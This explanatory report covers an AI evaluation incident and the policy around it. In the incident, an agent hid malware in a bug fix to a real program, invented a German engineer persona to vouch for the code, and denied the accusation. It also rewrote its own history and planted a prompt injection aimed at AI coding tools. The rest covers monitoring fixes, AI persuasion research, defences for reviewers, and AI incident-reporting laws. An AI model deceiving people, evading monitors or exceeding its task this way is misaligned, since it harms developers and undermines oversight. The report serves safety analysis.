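The most serious run lasted 34.5 hours. A Mythos agent searched the internet for words related to the exercise's fictional setting and, by coincidence, found a real program for scanning networks. It concluded that if it planted malicious code in the program, a computer inside the exercise would install that code with the next update. The program was unrelated to the exercise, so the plan couldn't have worked.

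The agent submitted a genuine bug fix with malware hidden in it. Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, noticed the malware and posted a warning, according to NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'*, a Reuters report. The agent denied it, then used a second account to pose as Lena Brandt, a German engineer who supposedly used the program and had checked the code herself.

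Willison (2026) reproduces excerpts from AISI's technical report. According to a summary of the agent's reasoning in these excerpts, it planned to post Brandt's comment a few minutes after its own reply so that the two would look independent. The agent then used the first account to thank the second for its "independent verification".

The agent also edited its earlier posts and rewrote the record of its code changes. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that the agent claimed it had accidentally left the malicious code in from private testing. The agent had reasoned that admitting a small mistake would make people trust its later code, according to WorkOS's *An agent invented a reviewer to get its pull request merged* (2026).

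The agent also tried to reach people outside the public discussion. In *UK Cyber Test*, Gooding counts five file transfers under false names. Two had malicious contents, and the other three contained arguments for the change. AISI couldn't tell whether the recipients had opened them. The agent hid a prompt injection in a bug report, aimed at any AI coding tool that might read it, much as the attacker did at Cline.

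Demir told Reuters that the replies made him wonder whether he was accusing someone unfairly. He ran the code in an isolated environment, asked Claude to help assess it, and concluded that he had been right. His test briefly gave the agent control of that environment, but the agent obtained no credentials. The maintainer agreed with Demir and refused the change for security reasons, though it is not known whether the maintainer would have done so without Demir's warning. AISI found no evidence of harm, but described the margin as narrow in several cases.

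### What the agent seemed to know about its targets

The agent had collected two developers' email addresses, confirmed that one address was in use, and studied when its target was usually online, so it evidently expected someone to read its messages. But it may not have understood that the developers were real, because it had mistaken them for part of the exercise, and an exercise can include simulated staff.

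In its reasoning, the agent sometimes seemed to recognise that it was acting in the real world, and at other times treated everything as part of the test. According to Digital Health Insights' *An AI agent faked identities and doctored its own history* (2026), it once concluded that it was probably on the real internet and carried on anyway. AISI could read only summaries of the reasoning from the model's provider, and it warns that these may not be accurate.

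Experts also disagreed about how much to blame the set-up. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that AISI had asked a system to hack and it had hacked. She worried that talk of a rogue AI would obscure the human decisions behind the incident. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the safety organisation Apollo Research, was more concerned that agents from several developers kept choosing routes their operators hadn't authorised.

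An error by AISI supports Mitchell's view. In the two most serious Mythos runs, the instructions wrongly ruled out the intended way into the simulated network, so the agent had reason to believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules. AISI hasn't confirmed that the error made the behaviour worse. AISI also hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone. But some agents went beyond the exercise even when they had the information to solve it properly, which supports Hobbhahn's concern.

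### How AISI found the behaviour and what it changed

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agent had used Tor while trying to create accounts. Staff traced the traffic to the malicious code on GitHub and stopped all related tests within an hour of the alert. By then, according to WorkOS, the worst run had already finished. The agent had also disguised its connection with a different service, which set off no alarm, so AISI was lucky that the agent tried Tor as well.

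AISI then used automated scans and human experts to review all 122 runs, which contained 212,840 messages. It notified GitHub, the affected developers and the two AI companies. It also began scanning about 40,000 earlier runs for similar behaviour and planned an independent review with METR.

In future evaluations, staff will have to justify giving an agent internet access, and AISI is building finer controls over what the agent can reach. It is also adding checks that each task can be solved by the intended route, and live monitoring that can block an action before it happens. Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American, "You just don't test without monitoring." AISI admitted that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and hadn't reconsidered quickly enough as models improved.

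A second AI model will do part of the monitoring by checking the agent's actions. It could catch a false identity within minutes, but a persuasive agent might mislead it, as this one tried to mislead Demir. Network controls are a useful backup because an agent can't get past them by persuasion.

### From a code reviewer to an evaluator

The incident shows that an agent can manufacture support without human help. It leaves open whether such support would influence a developer's evaluators, because the agent's target reviewed code and had no part in judging an AI model, and the invented supporter failed to get the code accepted.

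Automation reduces the time and effort the tactic takes. In the xz operation, more than two years passed between Tan's first contribution and the backdoor, while the agent conducted its whole campaign in a day and a half. The agent had no record of useful work, which may be why it was less convincing, but someone could run many such campaigns at once. Agents in the same evaluation also got past several sign-up checks, including four CAPTCHAs that GPT-5.6 Sol solved, so fake accounts that could vote in a public ranking may become easier to create.

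A similar campaign could target a fault report. Suppose the pharmacist reports the chatbot's dosing error on a public bug list, and three accounts claiming to belong to pharmacists reply that the dose is correct. A reviewer without medical training might close the report. In another AISI run, after GitHub suspended an agent's account, the agent posed as a human and submitted an appeal through a channel meant for people with complaints.

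### How persuasive AI is, and to whom

Researchers from AISI and several universities have measured how well AI persuades people when it is told to try. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a British policy proposal, chatted by text with a human or an AI without knowing which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group talked with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

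| Human persuaders | Change they caused, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Returning debaters, after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

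In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to a children's charity. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

AI's advantage seems to come largely from how much information it can produce. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the debaters' writing speed and length, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. False claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones, and participants could hardly tell when somebody was making things up.

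The participants were paid volunteers discussing political opinions, whereas an expert reviewer can run the code or repeat the question that produced a bad answer. AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among participants who already knew more about the issue (5.4 points, compared with 7.0 among those who knew less), but knowing about a policy isn't the same as being professionally suspicious. Each conversation also involved only one persuader, so the study can't show what effect invented supporters would add.

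When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again, typically ten months later, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline does little to protect a reviewer, who may need to be wrong for only a minute to accept malicious code or close a true report.

A large number of claims could also wear down an expert who believes none of them. If each claim takes five minutes to check, 12 claims take an hour, and 37 take about three hours. A reviewer with other work waiting might give in or stop checking.

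### Defences for a reviewer under pressure

Demir settled the argument by testing the code, and the number of people who disagreed with him made no difference to the result. A simple calculation shows why their number can mislead. Suppose a reviewer thinks a change is equally likely to be safe or malicious, and that an honest checker approves 90 per cent of safe changes and 30 per cent of malicious ones. If three checkers reach their verdicts independently and all approve, then:

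P(safe) = 0.9³ / (0.9³ + 0.3³) ≈ 0.96

But if the author controls all three accounts, all three will approve the change whether or not it is safe. Their approval is then no evidence of safety, so the chance that the change is safe remains 50 per cent.

Reviewers should therefore ask for something they can test and give no weight to comments that only express agreement. Honest users lose very little, because they can still add details that help reproduce a problem. For the dosing report, the reviewer could compare the chatbot's answer with a medical reference and ignore how many pharmacists had replied. Testing also helps with long arguments, since one good test can make most of the claims irrelevant.

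A second reviewer can catch what the first one misses, as long as the author can't supply that person. WorkOS warns that if an attacker can invent a convincing colleague, a rule requiring two approvals in practice requires only one. It suggests rejecting an approval from a device the author has also used, and it sells software for this. But an attacker could use a separate device for each account. It would be safer for the team to choose the second reviewer itself, from people it already knows, and have that person reach a verdict before seeing the first reviewer's.

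Requiring a second reviewer might still have failed at xz, because Tan had become one of the people the project trusted. The reviewer would also have needed to examine the finished release, since part of the backdoor was missing from the public source code. Many small projects have only one maintainer. An AI developer can more easily afford a second reviewer, and could reserve this check for decisions such as closing a report of serious harm or changing a safety score.

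Reviewers also need permission to take their time. Kumar's emails complained about delays, and Lena Brandt supposedly suffered from the bug every day. A team can set a rule that nothing changes until the reviewer is satisfied, and that nobody will blame the reviewer for the wait. Honest contributors will sometimes wait longer for a fix. The rule should apply to requests for approval or access. Teams should still read warnings promptly, since Cline's delay in answering Khan left its flaw open.

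For an evaluator, the same rule could mean keeping a model unreleased until any serious objection is resolved. A competitor might then invent objections to delay a launch, so the developer should hold people who raise objections to the same standard of evidence as people who dismiss them.

Finally, a team should keep a copy of every submission, including earlier versions of edited posts, where the submitter can't change it. Reuters could confirm Demir's account because archived GitHub messages survived. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler similarly says that if a company's AI agent can edit a record that investigators may later need, the company should keep a separate log that the agent can't alter. Saved copies may preserve passwords or medical details posted by mistake. A team can limit that risk by restricting who may read the old versions and deleting them after a fixed period, unless an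 investigation is under way.

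## Laws that create reporting channels and protect those who use them

If a developer ignores a report, the person who made it can sometimes take it to a public authority. California, New York and the European Union have each created channels for reports about advanced AI models, and they also require developers to report some incidents. A forged document can fool an official as easily as it can fool a company's reviewer, and the official may have the power to investigate or seek a fine.

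### Who can report, and to whom

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires developers that train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations to report any "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Members of the public may also report such incidents. Cal OES's web page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to a portal where both groups can report confidentially.

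New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In March 2026 the governor signed an amendment that brought it closer to California's law (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Developers and the public will report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services (New York State Senate, *Section 1422*, 2026), called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT (National Law Review, *New York RAISE Act*).

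In Europe, reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. Its whistleblower tool opened on 24 November 2025, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission encourages whistleblowers to report potential abuses of AI systems* (2025). *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) explains that the tool is for people with a professional connection to a developer, such as employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management.

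Everyone else has to use a separate complaint form. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, notes that consumers and public interest organisations can complain without any connection to the company. But the European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool* excludes complaints about the duties of companies that make general-purpose models. Only businesses that build such a model into their own products can complain about those duties, through the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*. The pharmacist who noticed the dosing error could therefore complain about the chatbot as a product, if the AI Office supervises it, but not about how its maker tested the underlying model.

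The main rules compare as follows in December 2026:

| Question | California | European Union | New York, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may report? | Developers and the public | Developers; insiders; anyone with a complaint the AI Office can handle | Developers and the public |
| How fast must a developer report? | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
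| Can reports be anonymous? | Guaranteed only for certain staff, inside large developers | Yes for insiders, no for complaints | The act doesn't address this |
| Who reviews them? | Office of Emergency Services | AI Office | DIGIT |
| What stays confidential? | Incident reports are exempt from public-records requests | The AI Office keeps reports and complaints confidential | Incident reports are exempt from public-records requests |
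| Can a developer correct its report? | Yes, but it doesn't have to | Yes, through regular updates and a final report | Yes, but it doesn't have to |
| What if an outsider knowingly lies? | No penalty in the act | Depends on national law | No penalty in the act |

The European deadlines come from a code of practice that developers can sign to show how they will meet the AI Act's requirements. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) summarises the deadlines.

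### What counts as an incident

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. One is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have contributed in a particular way, such as by giving expert help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

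Loss of control of a model counts only if it kills or injures someone, and the same is true of unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The remaining kind of incident, which requires no injury, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), as introduced in January, contains the same definition.

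These definitions leave out most of the ways an outsider could interfere with an evaluation. If a contractor falsified the grades on a test of network attacks, the developer would have to report it as a critical safety incident only if one of the four outcomes followed. The data theft at Mercor would probably not have counted either, because nobody has reported an injury from it, and neither would the pharmacist's dosing error, even if a child had died.

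The AI Act's definition of a serious incident is broader and includes the death of one person or serious harm to someone's health. Under the code, developers must also look for incidents in news reports, research papers and public databases, and give users and other outsiders a clear way to report them. This should uncover harm that nobody reported to the company, but it also creates more places to plant false reports. Someone could anonymously submit a false report to a public database and wait for a news site to repeat it, so the developer should check whether the two reports come from the same source.

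### Which reports an authority has to read

In both American states, the authority must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public. This limits the damage from a flood of false public reports, because officials can set them aside, but it also means they could leave a true one unread.

New York's office is also very new. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported the office's first full-time appointment in late September 2026, just over three months before the law takes effect. The office may get technical help from a new research centre at Binghamton University, which will test advanced AI systems and review developers' safety frameworks with DIGIT, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Checking a disputed incident report takes similar skills, although The Paypers doesn't list it among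 the centre's tasks.

### Why anonymity helps both honest and dishonest reporters

An authority that receives a confidential report knows who sent it but keeps the name from others. If the report is anonymous, the authority doesn't know who sent it. Anonymity is safer for the reporter because the authority has no name to leak, but it also makes fabricating a report less risky.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) treats anonymity as one of seven choices in designing a reporting system. Others include who submits reports and whether the law requires them to. The EU lets insiders stay anonymous but requires people who use the complaint form to identify themselves and provide contact details. This distinction makes sense because an insider risks losing a job and may be the only person able to reveal a hidden test result.

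The AI Office can't confirm that someone who uses the anonymous tool works for the developer. An outsider can claim to be an engineer, so the rule about professional connections excludes only people who admit they don't have one. The office can still judge whether a sender knows things that only an insider would know.

In California, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must give employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents an anonymous internal channel for reporting serious dangers or violations of the law. The developer must send the reporter monthly updates, so it needs a way to contact someone whose name it doesn't know. Officers and directors see the disclosures at least once a quarter, except any that accuse them personally.

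SB 53 also forbids developers of any size to retaliate against these employees for reporting to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people within the company. If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure probably contributed to a dismissal, the developer has to provide "clear and convincing" evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. This demanding standard helps employees because employers rarely admit why they fired someone.

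These protections don't apply equally to everyone who might discover a fault. SB 53's new rules cover employees, so someone who grades answers through a supplier like Mercor would probably not qualify. The EU's tool is open to contractors, and reports of AI Act breaches come under the EU's general law on whistleblowers from 2 August 2026, according to Pingen. New York's act has no equivalent to California's whistleblower rules, so employees there have to rely on other laws. It instead requires developers to register, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes.

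Laws that prohibit retaliation by the developer, such as SB 53, also do little against pressure from outsiders. A hacker exploiting a fault, or a group of fake accounts like those that pressed xz's maintainer, could try to frighten a reporter into silence. Keeping the reporter's name secret is a better defence against them, because they wouldn't know whom to threaten.

### How an authority could check a forged document

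Suppose someone working for a competitor forges a two-page test summary from a large AI developer, copying the layout of a genuine one that had leaked. According to the forgery, a new model broke into a simulated company network in 40 of 50 attempts. The EU's whistleblower tool receives the summary from a sender who claims to be an engineer at the developer and alleges that managers deleted the result before releasing the model.

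According to Pingen, the AI Office should confirm receipt of a report within seven working days and tell the sender within 14 whether it can handle the case. Neither reply means the office believes the claim. Staff should open any attachment on an isolated computer, as they should with any file from a stranger.

The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* describes a secure inbox through which staff can ask questions and the sender can answer anonymously. If the sender has submitted a file of test results, staff might ask for the run number, which team ran the test and where the sender found the file. A genuine engineer may know all this, while a forger would have to guess or make excuses. But an honest employee from another team might not know either, or might withhold a detail known to so few people that it could identify the sender. Staff should also avoid mentioning what they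 already know, since a forger could use it to improve the story.

The Commission doesn't explain on its page how staff verify documents. A sensible next step would be to ask the developer to preserve its records of all security tests from the previous six months, without mentioning the summary. A narrower request might reveal which document had leaked, and therefore who could have leaked it, and would also show a dishonest manager which record to delete.

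Staff could then compare the summary with the logs. If the run number belongs to a test of a different model, the document is probably forged. If the logs have no such run, the sender may have invented it or, as the sender claims, the managers may have deleted it. Records outside the managers' control could settle the question. For example, a cloud provider's bills might show whether the developer used much computing power at the time of the supposed test.

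A missing record is a weak reason to reject a report if the accused company could have altered its logs. Imagine 100 anonymous reports with internal documents, of which 80 are genuine and 20 forged. Intact logs confirm 95 per cent of the genuine documents and, because some forgers copy real details, 10 per cent of the forged ones. In the second row, developers have removed the relevant logs for half of the genuine reports:

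| State of the logs | Genuine reports confirmed | Forged reports confirmed | Reports left unconfirmed | Genuine share of the unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All intact | 76 | 2 | 22 | 18% |
| Removed for half of the genuine reports | 38 | 2 | 60 | 70% |

The proportions are invented, but in this example most unconfirmed reports are forgeries if the logs are intact, and most are true if developers have removed logs. In the second case, an official who dismissed the unconfirmed reports would be helping to hide the evidence.

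A more skilful forger could start with a real summary and change only the score. The run number, date and model would match, so staff would need to examine the model's recorded actions in each of the 50 attempts and count the successes themselves. That takes longer, but it doesn't rely on anyone to report the total honestly.

The office should give the sender feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. If it finds clear signs of forgery, it can close the case as false. Otherwise it should keep the document and record the claim as unconfirmed, because a later report from someone else might support it. It should not close the case as false merely because the sender stopped answering, since honest senders may also stop out of fear.

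### What a deadline does to a false claim

New York's 72-hour reporting period begins when a developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to have a "reasonable belief" that one has. Suppose that on a Friday evening a developer receives a letter, forged to look like it came from a hospital, saying that the company lost control of one of its models, which then injured a patient. If the letter is convincing enough to give managers a reasonable belief that this happened, they have until Monday evening to report it, but the hospital staff who could disprove it may be away until Monday morning.

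An accusation alone doesn't necessarily create a reasonable belief. But a large developer that fails to report a real incident risks a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, so its lawyers may prefer to report a doubtful claim. The forgery would then be in a government file, and DIGIT could pass it to other agencies. Someone who wanted to make a rival look unsafe to regulators would have partly succeeded, although the exemption from public-records requests should limit the wider damage.

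California gives a developer 15 days from discovering an incident to report it, which is enough time to call the hospital, ask for the patient's records and examine the model's logs. But if the report is true, someone who wants to suppress it has the same 15 days to threaten or bribe the reporter, or to send false witnesses to contradict them. If the reporter then withdraws the claim, the developer may decide that it never discovered an incident and has nothing to report.

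A saved copy of the original report reduces this risk if the developer treats a withdrawal as another claim to check. A reporter who writes "I was mistaken" should be able to explain the mistake. If the logs still support the original account, the developer should report the incident anyway.

Both states allow, but don't require, a developer to file an amended report when it learns more, so a false or incomplete first report could remain uncorrected. Only developers have this right. Neither act sets out a way for a member of the public to correct a report, though they can presumably write again.

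The European code handles uncertainty better. After the first report, a developer sends updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, then a final report within 60 days. The reports cover the sequence of events, the model's part in them and the root cause. The authority therefore hears about a possible danger early and should learn later whether the claim was true. For this to work, the first report should separate what the developer has confirmed from what others have told it. New York could move toward this approach without a new law, because the January text of the amendment lets DIGIT consider requiring more information after an incident.

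### Whether to punish people who lie

Both American acts penalize developers, but neither penalizes a member of the public who files a false report. In California, a large developer that makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk can face a penalty of up to $1 million, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. New York's amendment has a similar rule but a higher maximum for repeated violations, and it adds a penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to correct false information in a company's registration.

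General laws against fraud or defamation may apply to people who knowingly make false reports. SB 53 protects employees only if they have reasonable cause to believe what they disclose, so those who lie lose its protection. The EU's whistleblower law leaves penalties for knowingly false reports to the member states.

A specific penalty would probably deter few of the people described here, because a forger who reports anonymously, perhaps from another country, is hard to find. An honest engineer with incomplete evidence is much easier to identify and might worry that a mistake would look like a lie. If lawmakers add a penalty, it should apply only when the authority can prove that the reporter knew the claim was false.

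### When the first figures are due

California's Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, starting on 1 January 2027. The Attorney General must produce a separate summary of employees' reports. New York's first summary is due in January 2028. Neither state had reached its first deadline for official figures by December 2026. The Commission's page on the whistleblower tool doesn't give the number of reports.

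The American summaries will contain only anonymised totals, which protects reporters and companies' trade secrets. But if a state receives only two or three reports in a year, a competitor might still guess which companies they concern. The states could instead give a range for the number of incidents. Neither law requires the authority to count false reports, but the states could also publish the percentage of public reports that officials read and the percentage they confirmed, which would show whether fabricated reports had become a serious problem.
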